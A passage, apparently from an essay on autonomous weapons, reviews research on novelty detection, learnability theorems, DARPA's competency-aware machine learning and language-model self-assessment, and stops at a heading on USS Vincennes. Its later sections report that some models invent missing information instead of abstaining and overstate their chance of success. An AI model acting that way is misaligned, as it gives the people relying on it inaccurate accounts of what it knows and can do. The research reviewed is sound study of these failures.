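Shaya also tested a network with broader radar training, SARATR-X, which its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images. It relied on the background more than his original network did, and it was only 16.8 per cent accurate in the new scenes. Neither network coped with the change of scene, but Shaya tested only one broadly trained network, with one training recipe, and he notes that other researchers ranked the two networks in the opposite order.

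His last experiment bears on Simpson's remedy of better training data. When no vehicle had training images within 45 degrees of the test angle, accuracy was 22.4 per cent. Shaya then added images at the test angle for all but a few vehicles. Accuracy on those few fell to 9.0 per cent, and the network mostly labelled them as vehicles it had been trained on at that angle. An army that fills the gaps in its image library one vehicle at a time could therefore make its classifier worse at recognising the vehicles that still lack images.

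A flag would have been valuable in all of these cases because the classifier's accuracy had collapsed, even though every vehicle was on its list. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) includes such a case among its tests of unusual inputs, using two familiar MSTAR vehicles seen from 30 degrees above the horizon, an angle at which they cast shorter radar shadows. A flag designed to detect only new kinds of vehicle would correctly leave these images unmarked, but it would not warn an operator that the classifier had become unreliable.

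### Missing features and new ones

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that the best detectors of this sort succeed mainly by registering the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones.

Most of a network's features are numbers that rise when a particular pattern appears in the image, perhaps the edge of a turret or a row of wheels. The raw score for "tank" is a weighted sum of these features, with large positive weights on the ones typical of tanks. An object of a new kind usually activates fewer features, so all its raw scores tend to be low. A detector that flags any object whose highest raw score is low will then catch it, even if the network has no feature for anything that makes the object distinctive.

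Dietterich and Guyer found support for this in ordinary photographs. They trained one network on six of the ten classes in a standard collection. Images from those classes strongly activated about ten features on average, compared with about six for images from the other four. In another experiment, they blurred the main object in each photograph to see which features depended on it. For the novel image with the strongest novelty signal, the highest raw score was about 7.5 points below the typical level for a known object, and 6.2 of those points came from features that a familiar object would normally have activated.

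They also tested two predictions. If detectors respond to missing features, hiding a known object should make it look novel. Blurring the known objects reduced the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54, which is close to chance. Training the network on more kinds of object should also help, because it gives the network more specific features. They chose 10 known and 10 novel classes, and training the network on 80 others as well as the known ones raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89. The network never saw the 10 novel classes during training, so a designer can improve a flag without predicting exactly what it will encounter.

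The hypothesis also implies that flags will fail in some cases. Some combine harvesters run on tracks, and many have a long unloading pipe that resembles a gun barrel. If a network's tank features respond to tracks, a large metal body and a barrel, such a harvester activates most of them and raises no flag, even though a person would notice its cutting head at once. A real tank under camouflage netting may look novel because the netting hides so many of its familiar features. An enemy can exploit both weaknesses. Dietterich and Guyer expect that it would be very easy to alter an image of a novel object so that it passed as familiar, though they did not try this.

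Novelty flags also fail when a picture contains both a familiar and a novel object. If an ambulance is parked beside a tank, the tank activates all the expected features, so the highest raw score stays high and the ambulance goes undetected. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding each object first and scoring it separately. They also propose detectors for image content that is interesting in some general way, which could raise a flag when that content activates few known features.

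The results from the bird photographs fit the hypothesis. The networks were somewhat worse at detecting plants and fungi as novel than at detecting non-bird animals, even though plants and fungi are about as far from birds on the family tree as anything in the collection. Lang and colleagues suggest that this is because plants often appear in the background of bird photographs, which would make them familiar to the networks even though they are not labeled.

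Dietterich and Guyer think this reliance on familiarity probably results inherently from learning from data that lacks the novel classes. Their claim describes how flags work and does not imply that they always fail, so it differs from the structural premise it resembles. A hunter who holds fire because nothing in the thicket looks enough like a deer has done all that the normative premise requires, even if he never realises that a child is there. He would fail if the child wore a brown coat and moved like a deer, and a flag would likewise fail on a novel object that looked familiar enough. Animals may share the limitation. Dietterich and Guyer cite a 1970 experiment in which kittens raised seeing only vertical or only horizontal lines became virtually blind to contours in the other direction.

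### Familiar objects in misunderstood situations

The main criticism of these experiments is that they test whether a flag can pick out unfamiliar objects, while the situation reading of the structural premise concerns familiar objects whose circumstances the machine gets wrong. The withheld classes are usually other vehicles in similar images.

The T-72 tank, one of MSTAR's ten vehicles, is in service with both the Russian and the Ukrainian armies, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar objects would flag neither friendly nor enemy T-72s. A radar image cropped closely around the vehicle may also leave out a crew that is trying to surrender. Shaya's tests go beyond withheld vehicles to new scenes and angles, but they still measure whether the network can identify the vehicle type.

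Defenders of novelty flags can reply that no single safeguard has to do everything. A flag that stops an attack on the harvester saves the farmer's life, and identification systems or a human observer can deal with friendly tanks and surrender. Defenders can also propose that the flag monitor a wider image, people on foot, radio traffic and the positions of friendly units, and stop the attack when any of these looks unusual.

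This is a reasonable programme, but it makes false alarms more frequent. Suppose a weapon runs ten independent checks on its circumstances and each wrongly flags 5 per cent of ordinary encounters. The chance that at least one of them goes off in an ordinary encounter is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40.

The weapon would then stop or ask in two out of five normal cases. Designers could bring the overall rate back to about 5 per cent by limiting each check to a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent, but each check would then miss more of the strange situations.

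## A theorem on when novelty detection can be learned

Lee and Kim's novelty flag did well on one group of withheld vehicles and worse when they swapped the groups. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method can work on every group unless something restricts what the novel objects are like. "Out-of-distribution detection" is the usual research term for detecting novelty. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

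### What counts as learning

In their setting, a program must learn open-set recognition from labelled examples of known objects, with no examples of novel ones. It then receives a mixture of both, without information about what share is novel.

Fang and colleagues start from a list of possible worlds, each specifying what the known and novel objects look like and how common the novel ones are. They also fix a family of rules, such as all those a network of a certain size could represent. Detection is learnable if a single method, given enough examples, can perform as close as required to the best rule in the family for that world, in every world on the list. The number of examples needed may depend on how close the performance must be, but not on which world the program is in.

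This standard is strict because a method fails it by doing badly in a single world. It is also lenient, because the method only has to match the best available rule, which may itself make many mistakes.

### Vehicles that share a length

Suppose a sensor measures only an object's length, to the nearest metre. Of the known vehicles, 60 per cent are 7 metres long and 40 per cent are 9 metres. The novel objects are harvesters, half of them 9 metres long and half 11. A sensible rule accepts objects of 7 metres and flags those of 11, but it is unclear whether it should accept or flag those of 9. The table gives the share of all objects that each of two rules gets wrong, counting a missed harvester and a wrongly flagged known vehicle as equally bad.

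| Situation | Flag only 11 metres | Flag 9 and 11 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of objects are novel, half 9 metres and half 11 | 5% | 36% |
| 80% are novel, half 9 metres and half 11 | 40% | 8% |
| 80% are novel, all 11 metres | 0% | 8% |

The training examples look the same in all three situations because they contain only known vehicles. A method that learns from them alone will therefore treat 9 metres the same way in all three, and will do much worse than the best rule in at least one. Tossing a coin at 9 metres only gives error rates between the two columns. A million more examples would give a more precise estimate of the 60:40 split but no information about harvesters.

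The general proof uses the same idea. Let u be the share of objects that are novel, f the share of known objects that a rule wrongly flags, and m the share of novel objects that it misses. Its error rate is

(1 − u) × f + u × m,

which is a straight line as u goes from 0 to 1. The lowest achievable error rate is not. In the example it rises along 0.5u until u is about 0.44, then falls along 0.4(1 − u). A method that doesn't know u must commit to one straight line, and a straight line cannot follow a bend.

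Fang and colleagues prove that such a bend makes detection unlearnable, and that overlap between known and novel objects causes a bend if the family contains both rules that handle known objects perfectly and rules that never miss a novel one. With several known classes, handling known objects perfectly includes labelling them correctly, which no rule can do if tanks and trucks sometimes look alike. Fang and colleagues conjecture that detection may then be learnable in some special cases despite the overlap.

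*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), by the same group, extends the results to AUROC, which does not depend on how common novel objects are. The difficulty here is that the best ranking depends on the kind of novel object. If every novel object were 9 metres long, the best ranking would treat 7 metres as more familiar than 9, for an AUROC of 0.8. If every novel object were 7 metres long, that ranking would get 0.3 and the reverse ranking 0.7. The training examples give no reason to prefer either ranking.

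### A better sensor does not settle it

Fang and colleagues show that novelty detection can be unlearnable even if known and novel objects never share a measurement. A sensor sharp enough to tell a 9-metre harvester from a 9-metre truck might therefore not solve the problem. The result assumes that there is no limit to how many different inputs the rules can accept, and that the family of rules has a finite VC dimension. VC dimension measures how flexible a family of rules is, and ordinary networks of fixed size have a finite one. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension is normally enough to guarantee learning.

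Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) dropped both assumptions in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* and still found that detection could be impossible. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps. Suppose a more exact sensor recorded no training vehicle of 8.37 metres. Perhaps known vehicles of that length exist but were not in the sample, or perhaps only harvesters are that long. A method that flags every vehicle in a gap will wrongly flag many known ones, and a method that accepts them all will miss novel ones.

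They prove that no method can guarantee an error rate below u × (1 − u) in every such world. If one object in ten is novel, that bound is 9 per cent, hardly better than the 10 per cent error rate of a program that never flags anything. They also used such a case to disprove Fang and colleagues' conjecture that detection is learnable whenever a family of rules simple enough for ordinary learning contains a perfect one.

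### Restrictions that make detection possible

Garov and Chaudhuri's other results are more encouraging. Suppose engineers know that every novel object differs in length from every known one by more than half a metre. The program can then accept any object whose length is within half a metre of a training example's and flag the rest. It will never accept a novel object, and it will wrongly flag fewer known ones as the examples cover more of the range of known lengths.

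Without further assumptions, a program using this method eventually collects enough examples and stops, but nobody can say in advance how many it will need. If engineers also know a limit on how widely the known objects vary, they can calculate beforehand how many examples will be enough. The difference would matter to an army that has to budget for trials. The table combines the two groups' results.

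| What is assumed | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| Known and novel objects never share a measurement | Not in general |
| They never share one, and only finitely many measurements are possible | Yes, with a large enough network |
| They always differ by more than a known distance | Yes |
| They never share one, and either group thins out gradually, at a limited rate | Yes |
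| They never share one, and the known objects fill a region with no dents or holes | Not in general, with two or more measurements |

The row about finitely many measurements seems to cover every digital camera. But a 128 by 128 pixel image with 256 shades of grey can take 256¹⁶³⁸⁴ forms, a number with more than 39,000 digits. With no other assumption, a program would need examples of almost every possible picture of a tank before it could safely treat an unseen one as novel.

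The distance assumption is more useful. It is plausible for a fishing boat among tanks but much less plausible for a tracked harvester, and Fang and colleagues leave open the question of detecting novel objects this close to known ones. No one can confirm the assumption from examples of known objects alone. If a harvester falls within half a metre of a known vehicle, the program accepts it without warning.

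Two recent papers find that an assumption is also necessary in related problems. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) examines detectors that keep adjusting to unlabelled inputs after deployment. Unusual inputs may come from new objects or from familiar ones whose appearance has drifted. Without an assumption that separates these cases, no method can guarantee a limit on false alarms while keeping its full power to detect novelty.

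*Learning to Test* (2026) compares two systems that behave identically wherever engineers have baseline data, but only one stays within its limits in new conditions. If enough of the new conditions lie outside the baseline, a test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate will catch the faulty system at most 5 per cent of the time. The engineers can see that conditions have changed, but they cannot tell from their data whether the change matters. A system that flagged novelty perfectly would therefore still lack part of second-order competence.

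### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, in a common type of network, softmax confidence can fail to flag even inputs that are nothing like the training data. These networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides all possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region the raw scores change at constant rates.

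Multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. If the raw scores there change at different rates, the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit. Softmax depends only on these gaps, so the confidence approaches 1. With two classes, a gap of 3 gives a confidence of 0.953, and a gap of 9 gives 0.9999.

The proof requires that no two classes have scores that change identically in the outer region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. However, Hein and colleagues found a similar failure when they tested four image classifiers. They scaled up random noise until each network was 99.9 per cent confident, then brought the pixels back into the permitted range.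 Every network still gave more than 98 per cent of the resulting images a confidence above 95 per cent.

Training can reduce this problem. Hein and colleagues taught a network to be unsure about noise, and its average confidence on noise fell from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest possible value with ten classes. But its average confidence on photographs of unfamiliar things was still 0.764. They also show that radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on distance from the training examples, give nearly equal probability to every class when an input is far from those examples. Even in a ReLU network, a method such as OpenMax might catch a far-off input, because it compares raw scores with their usual values. The theorem is therefore about a particular design and a particular score, and engineers can change both.

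### Answers to a different question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, offer an explanation for failures on ordinary photographs. A low confidence score means that the network spreads its probability over several known labels. A large distance between features means that the network's description of the image is unusual. Neither measures whether the object is of a new kind. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane "cat" if the airplane has the features the network uses to separate the two animals.

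They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to learn to tell dogs from cats, and a detector based on its features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. For larger networks, they trained a simple detector on the features of both known and novel images, which gave it information no real detector would have. It still could not completely separate the two groups, even with features from the largest network they tested, which had been trained on internet-scale data.

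An extra class for "anything else" helped only when its examples resembled the novel objects that came later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It reliably put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters and mice.

They also consider programs that estimate how common an image would be among known objects. The chance that an object is novel depends on how common its appearance is among novel objects compared with known ones, but examples of known objects can be used to estimate only the latter. In the vehicle example, 40 per cent of known vehicles are 9 metres long, but whether to flag that length depends on how common it is among harvesters. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends a related result from 2021 about detectors that reduce each input to a single score. Under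 mild conditions, two quite different collections of inputs can produce exactly the same spread of scores.

Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that using such classifiers for novelty detection is "fundamentally flawed". A smoke alarm is useful even though it detects smoke rather than fire. Their specially informed detector was linear, so a more complex one might extract more from the same features. A second sensor could also add information that those features lack.

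### What the theorems do for the structural premise

The theorems support the premise's claim that no amount of training is enough, provided that training means collecting more examples of known objects and nobody knows anything about the novel ones. They do not support the rest of the premise, which attributes the failure to how engineers build the classifier, because Fang and colleagues' proofs define an algorithm as any procedure that turns examples into a rule. A person who had only the list of vehicle lengths would face the same three situations and could do no better.

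A detector can also fail the definition of learnability because of a few contrived cases and still work well in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods succeed because real data have convenient properties. This is less reassuring in war, where an enemy can try to remove those properties.

A more accurate premise would be that a classifier trained only on known objects is not guaranteed to recognise unfamiliar ones as unfamiliar unless somebody supplies a true assumption about them. For example, a commander who keeps a weapon away from farmland supplies one.

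### What people know beforehand

Critics of autonomous weapons can reply that people already make many such assumptions. A soldier whose recognition training included no harvesters still knows that farms use big machines, that farmers cut wheat in summer and that tanks seldom drive up and down a field in rows. She has a rough idea of both u and what harvesters look like.

Prior knowledge of this kind can make up for missing examples. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) assumes that the correct label depends on only a few features. A rule that uses few features and fits enough examples will then probably stay accurate in new surroundings, as long as the relevant features still take sufficiently similar values. If only the turret and tracks matter, for instance, a change of background need not make the rule less accurate. The theorem concerns correct labelling rather than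 novelty detection.

Engineers can give programs prior knowledge too. Dietterich and Guyer did this by training a network on additional classes, although Li and colleagues found that larger networks and more data brought only slow progress on difficult cases. People's assumptions can also be wrong. A soldier who believes all the farmers have fled may be less likely than a stranger to recognise a harvester.

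An experiment could help settle whether people detect novel objects better than machines do. Soldiers and programs would learn the same set of vehicles, and an outside team would choose the novel objects only after both had finished training. The researchers would compare how many novel objects each group missed at the same rate of false alarms. If the soldiers did better, the researchers could repeat the test with the fields and roads cropped out and the date withheld. If the soldiers' advantage then disappeared, it would have come from context, which engineers could give to a broadly trained program in a further trial.

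If the soldiers still did better than that program, especially on objects chosen to defy both groups' expectations, the critics would have evidence of a difference between people and current machines. If the program did as well as the soldiers, the case for treating the two differently would be much weaker. The soldiers would also have to work under something like the pressure of combat, because rested volunteers with time to think would do better than soldiers in combat.

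## Machines that report their own competence

Most novelty flags are meant to detect unfamiliar objects, but a machine can also fail with familiar ones, such as a known missile seen from a new angle. A machine that could estimate its own chance of success might handle both problems. In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, started a programme called Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) to build such machines.

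### What DARPA asked for

DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) illustrates the aim with a passenger who must choose between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. An experienced car reports that it distinguishes people from objects with 90 per cent accuracy in such conditions and has done the task more than 1,000 times. A newer car reports 99 per cent accuracy but fewer than 100 attempts.

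If the newer car had made one mistake in 100 attempts, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval would put its true error rate at no more than about 5.4 per cent, well below the experienced car's 10 per cent. The passenger should therefore take the newer car, provided that tonight's rain resembles the rain in its record. The passenger cannot tell from the accuracy figures whether it does.

DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)* summarises the call for proposals, which asked for systems that would record the conditions they had met, describe their own behaviour as simple strategies, such as driving slowly on dirt roads, and combine the two in "competency statements" that a person could understand. Demonstrations on military platforms would follow. According to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks proposals for CAML program*, the problems of interest included object recognition,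 and DARPA would test the accuracy of the machine's report, not how people perceived its competence. A system could therefore pass even if its operators ignored its warnings.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence* lists contracts worth a total of $20.9 million for SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne and BAE Systems. DARPA also funded a robot-navigation project at Charles River Analytics, whose *Scientists Teach Artificial Intelligence Agents to Know Their Own Strengths* describes a simulated agent that learned to stay well clear of obstacles on slippery ground and to take the shortest path on normal ground. The team could recover both strategies from the agent's behaviour alone.

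In July 2020 BAE Systems delivered software that checks whether a machine has entered an environment it was not trained for. The company's *MindfuL™ technology to provide transparency and build user trust* (2020) gives examples of the messages an operator would receive. One warns that the machine has navigated obstacles in rain only 100 times, with 80 per cent accuracy, and ends "manual override recommended".

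### An obstacle detector that rates itself

*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes BAE's test on a simulated self-driving car. A network estimated the distance to obstacles from camera images, and the car had to manoeuvre around anything within 8 metres. The team generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them. A second program learned to group the images by condition and to predict how well the network would perform in each group.

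CAML's contractors had to specify measures for grading such reports. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) lists four measures, which the table shows alongside BAE's results.

| Measure | Question it answers | BAE's result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the report capture everything that affects competence? | Above 95% |
| Correctness | Does it capture the effect of each influence? (BAE checked whether it predicted the network's strategy.) | 90% for a single strategy, 100% for a range of likely ones |
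| Fidelity | Does it predict the level of performance accurately? | 80% with a coarse summary of conditions, 99% with full detail |
| Reliability | Does the machine keep to the level it stated? | No figure |

These scores are high, but the second program had learned from simulated images of the same kinds of weather. Planer and Sierchio report no test in a kind of weather absent from the training images, which is the test that matters most for the structural premise.

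Little has been published about CAML's results. BAE's paper is very short, and DARPA's web page *CAML* states that the work is complete but gives no findings. The fullest accounts of a method come from the University of Colorado Boulder and its partners. Their papers acknowledge a DARPA contract whose number directly follows that of Charles River's CAML contract, but do not name the programme, so the connection is probable but not certain.

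### Rehearsing a task before attempting it

In *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022) worked with a simulated robot arm that pushes a ball to a target. Their method estimates the arm's chance of success in five steps.

1. Record the arm making random movements, and train a network to predict what follows each one. This network, called a world model, gives a range of possible results and their probabilities.
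2. Observe the arm and the ball once, at the start of the task.
3. Let the arm's planner choose a movement, draw one possible result from the world model, and repeat until the task ends. This produces one imagined attempt.
4. Produce many imagined attempts, for example 100.
5. Count how many meet a standard set by the user, such as getting the ball to the target within 15 seconds. If 83 of them do, report 83 per cent confidence.

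Acharya and her colleagues compared these forecasts with the outcomes from 1,000 starting positions. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success counting as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the attempt succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. Always forecasting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25.

Their world model scored 0.088 on average, against 0.162 and 0.199 for two simpler models. They also tried a task in which a moving cart balances a pole. With random noise added to the cart's movements, their model scored 0.175 and the simpler ones scored 0.313 and 0.485, both worse than always forecasting 0.5. The comparisons are more informative than the scores, because an easy task also produces low scores. If the arm succeeded nine times in ten, a constant forecast of 0.9 would score 0.09.

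The rehearsal takes place inside the world model, so it omits whatever the model omits. Smith made the same point about Thule. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts reflect randomness in the data but not gaps in the training, and they left unfamiliar situations for later work.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022) trained several world models and measured how much their predictions differed. Large differences suggest that the training data contained too little about the situation.

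| Condition | Disagreement between models (bits) | Forecast chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.376 | 99.6% |
| Noisy movements | 0.508 | 75.2% |
| States outside the range of the training data | 0.690 | 84.3% |

Disagreement was greatest in the unfamiliar condition, as it should be. But the forecast was more optimistic there than in the noisy condition, so an operator who saw only the forecasts would prefer to send the robot into a situation it had never trained for. The paper does not report how often the arm succeeded there, so the forecast of 84.3 per cent may have been accurate. But an operator could not tell from that number alone that it was less well founded than the other forecasts, and the same was true of the classifier's 0.976 for the harvester. The disagreement figure provides that information, much as a novelty flag would.

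In a later paper, *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023) include the effects of limited training in the forecast itself. They report calibrated estimates on two simulated problems, meaning that outcomes given an 80 per cent chance happened about 80 per cent of the time.

### Changing course after a surprise

A forecast made at the start can go out of date. Under the same contract, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, studied a simulated vehicle that delivers cargo to one of three destinations, with craters and dust as hazards. At each step, a program compares the obstacles in view with those its world model predicted and computes a surprise index, the total probability of all results less likely than the one observed.

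Suppose the model gives a 90 per cent chance of seeing two craters, 8 per cent for three and 2 per cent for four. If three appear, four was the only less likely outcome, so the index is 0.02. When the index falls below 0.05, the program runs a new set of simulated attempts and sends the vehicle to whichever destination now has the best forecast.

Conlon and his colleagues moved the obstacles partway through the trip without updating the vehicle's map. Over 100 attempts, the vehicle made significantly more deliveries with this method than when it made only one forecast at the start or chose a destination at random. It acted on its own assessment without having to explain it to anyone. However, its world model was an exact copy of the simulator except for the new obstacles, an advantage that no weapon would have.

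*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) extended the work to a wheeled robot in a laboratory, with sandbags and a cardboard box as obstacles. A human supervisor received labels ranging from "very bad confidence" to "very good confidence". In simulation, the average agreement between prediction and observation was 0.88 when the robot's model included an area of rough ground, 0.16 when the model omitted it, and 0.08 when an unexpected wall blocked the path.

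The comparison took 0.003 seconds, but each new forecast took about 46 seconds, most of the minute that the Patriot crew had before firing on the Tornado. A weapon that had time to wait could stop as soon as the comparison showed a problem, then make a new forecast of its chances.

Designers must also decide which quantities the program should monitor. In this experiment, it monitored the robot's position. A weapon that checked only whether a vehicle moved as expected would not detect that it had mistaken a harvester for a tank if the harvester moved like one.

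*IxDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023), the closest of these projects to combat, analysed a program that commanded troops in the strategy game StarCraft II. In 1,000 games, the program destroyed its main target 36 per cent of the time, lost all its units 25 per cent of the time, and ran out of time in the rest. The analysis tool measured the program's confidence in its actions and how far events departed from its expectations. It could not measure familiarity, because the program had not learned the set of world models this requires. The game gave the program labelled information about the units on the map, so it never had to recognise a target from an image.

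### Models that can answer "I don't know"

General-purpose language models generate text rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels. Given a description of the harvester, such a model could answer "harvester", "some kind of farm machine" or "I don't know", and a vision-language model could do the same with a photograph. The structural premise, read as a claim about missing labels, therefore does not apply to them. But they may still fail to answer "I don't know" when they should. Researchers have tested this mainly with text.

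*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. In one, someone asks how much medicine to give a dog that needs 5 milligrams per kilogram, but does not give the dog's weight. Other questions rest on false premises, ask about matters of opinion or concern events after the model's training. The researchers also took problems from standard mathematics and science tests and deleted the information needed to solve them.

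One study tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and measured how often each held back from a definite answer when it should have. The rate ranged from near 100% on one set of unknowable questions to near zero on a set of medical ones. Size made little difference. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) performed about equally well.

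Additional training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Two models with this training abstained 24 per cent less on average than comparable models without it. They often invented the missing information or gave a definite answer even when their written reasoning expressed doubt.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better or worse. Another language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders on only 88 per cent of a sample. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but imperfect grading is unlikely to explain a range from nearly always to almost never.

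Chow's rule suggests one reason why reasoning training might have this effect. Such training often rewards a model for a correct final answer. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, the penalties for abstaining and for error are equal, and Chow's threshold of 1 − A/E falls to 0. The model then does best by always guessing. Kirichenko and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but they found that a training stage of this kind reduced abstention in another family of models. If the explanation is right, developers could reduce the problem by rewarding appropriate abstention. This would count against the structural premise that no amount of training can help.

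A carefully written instruction to the models also increased abstention, although Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it corrects the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally register whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it cannot. Part of the problem may therefore be that a model contains useful information about its limits that does not affect its answer.

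The normative premise concerns situations that exceed the agent's own competence, even if someone else could handle them. Most of AbstentionBench tests something slightly different, which is whether a model abstains from questions that no one could answer as asked. Even a vet, for example, could not work out the dog's dose without its weight. The questions about events after the model's training do test what the premise requires, because someone who had read the news could answer them. Experiments that ask a model to predict its own success test it more broadly.

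### Predicted and actual success

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, but most could tell better than chance which tasks they would complete. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, though Anthropic's Claude models did improve. On multi-step tasks, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along.

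*Blind Spots* (October 2026) includes some of the newest models tested in this way. Each model read a description of a task to be done by typing commands into a computer and estimated its chance of success before starting. The table shows how far the average estimate exceeded the actual success rate.

| Model | Easier tasks (TBLite) | Harder tasks (TB2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 points | 15 points |
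| Tmax-9B | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 points | 41 points |

All the models lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but not by enough. Judging finished work can be just as difficult. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model that reviewed work after completion predicted a 77 per cent success rate, but the true rate was 22 per cent. Asking models to look for bugs tended to give the most accurate estimates, though the models were still overconfident.

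Overconfidence in these models is easy to correct when new tasks resemble those used to measure it. An engineer who measured GLM-5.2's 13-point excess on the easier tasks could subtract 13 points from its estimates on the harder ones, leaving an average error of 2 points. The same method would leave an average error of 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B. In an unfamiliar situation, however, the engineer has no results from which to calculate the correction.

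An average also doesn't show whether a model can tell easy tasks from hard ones. Suppose a machine faces 50 easy tasks, where it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and 50 hard ones, where it succeeds 30 per cent of the time. The machine follows Chow's rule, with a penalty of 1 for each refusal. The table compares three ways of forecasting.

| Forecast for easy and hard tasks | Average overconfidence | Total cost if an error costs 5 | Total cost if an error costs 2 |
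|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 0 points | 100 | 80 |
| 0.98 and 0.70 | 24 points | 75 | 80 |
| 0.90 and 0.30 | 0 points | 75 | 60 |

When the penalty for an error is 5, the threshold is 0.8. The machine that always forecasts 0.60 refuses every task, even though its average forecast is exactly right. The overconfident machine attempts only the easy tasks and does as well as the accurate one. When the penalty is 2, the threshold falls to 0.5, and the overconfident machine attempts the hard tasks too. Its overconfidence does harm only when it pushes a forecast over the threshold.

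### Saying, predicting and acting

These experiments involve three abilities: saying "I don't know", predicting one's own success accurately, and acting on that prediction. A machine can have one without the others. Reasoning models may detect that a problem is unsolvable and still answer it. Barkan and colleagues found that models made roughly rational decisions given their estimates of their own success, but the estimates were too optimistic, so the decisions turned out badly. After experiencing failures, some models became less overconfident and made better decisions, while others did not. Armies could give weapons such experience in exercises, but could not let them learn by wrongly killing people.

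The normative premise does not require a machine to report anything. A drone that turns back from the harvester spares the farmer even if it sends no message. A message becomes necessary when the machine detects the problem but only a person can stop the attack, and that person must understand it in time to act.

Some ability to predict success is necessary, but it need not produce exact probabilities. The forecasts must distinguish cases in which the weapon should fire from cases in which it should not, and someone or something must then act on them. The delivery vehicle that changed its destination both predicted its success and acted on the prediction, though in a very simple world.

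The forecast must also use the right definition of success. In Acharya's method, the user chooses that definition. If success means destroying the object labelled "tank", a strike on the harvester mislabelled as a tank is a success, and even a perfectly calibrated machine could report a 99 per cent chance of it. A forecast relevant to permissible killing would have to count that strike as a failure, along with a strike on a tank whose crew is surrendering. The world model would then need to represent farm machinery and surrender, so the situation reading of the structural premise applies to self-prediction too.

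Apart from the StarCraft game, none of the experiments described here involved choosing targets, and none had an opponent trying to make a machine misjudge its own competence. (*Agentic Uncertainty* calls its bug-finding instructions "adversarial", but they only ask a model to criticise the work.) An enemy could make a good record in trials misleading. Suppose a machine succeeds 80 per cent of the time when it forecasts an 80 per cent chance of success. An enemy who learned what the failures had in common could recreate those conditions, and the machine might then fail every time while still forecasting 80 per cent.

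## Human judgement under pressure aboard USS Vincennes and in a Soviet bunker

Defenders of autonomous weapons point out that people misjudge their own competence too. The Patriot crews of 2003 erred partly by trusting an automatic label. Aboard USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser in the Persian Gulf, the computer's data were accurate but the crew misread the situation. On 3 July 1988 they mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Five years earlier, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had disbelieved a machine that falsely reported missiles.

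### Why the crew expected an attack

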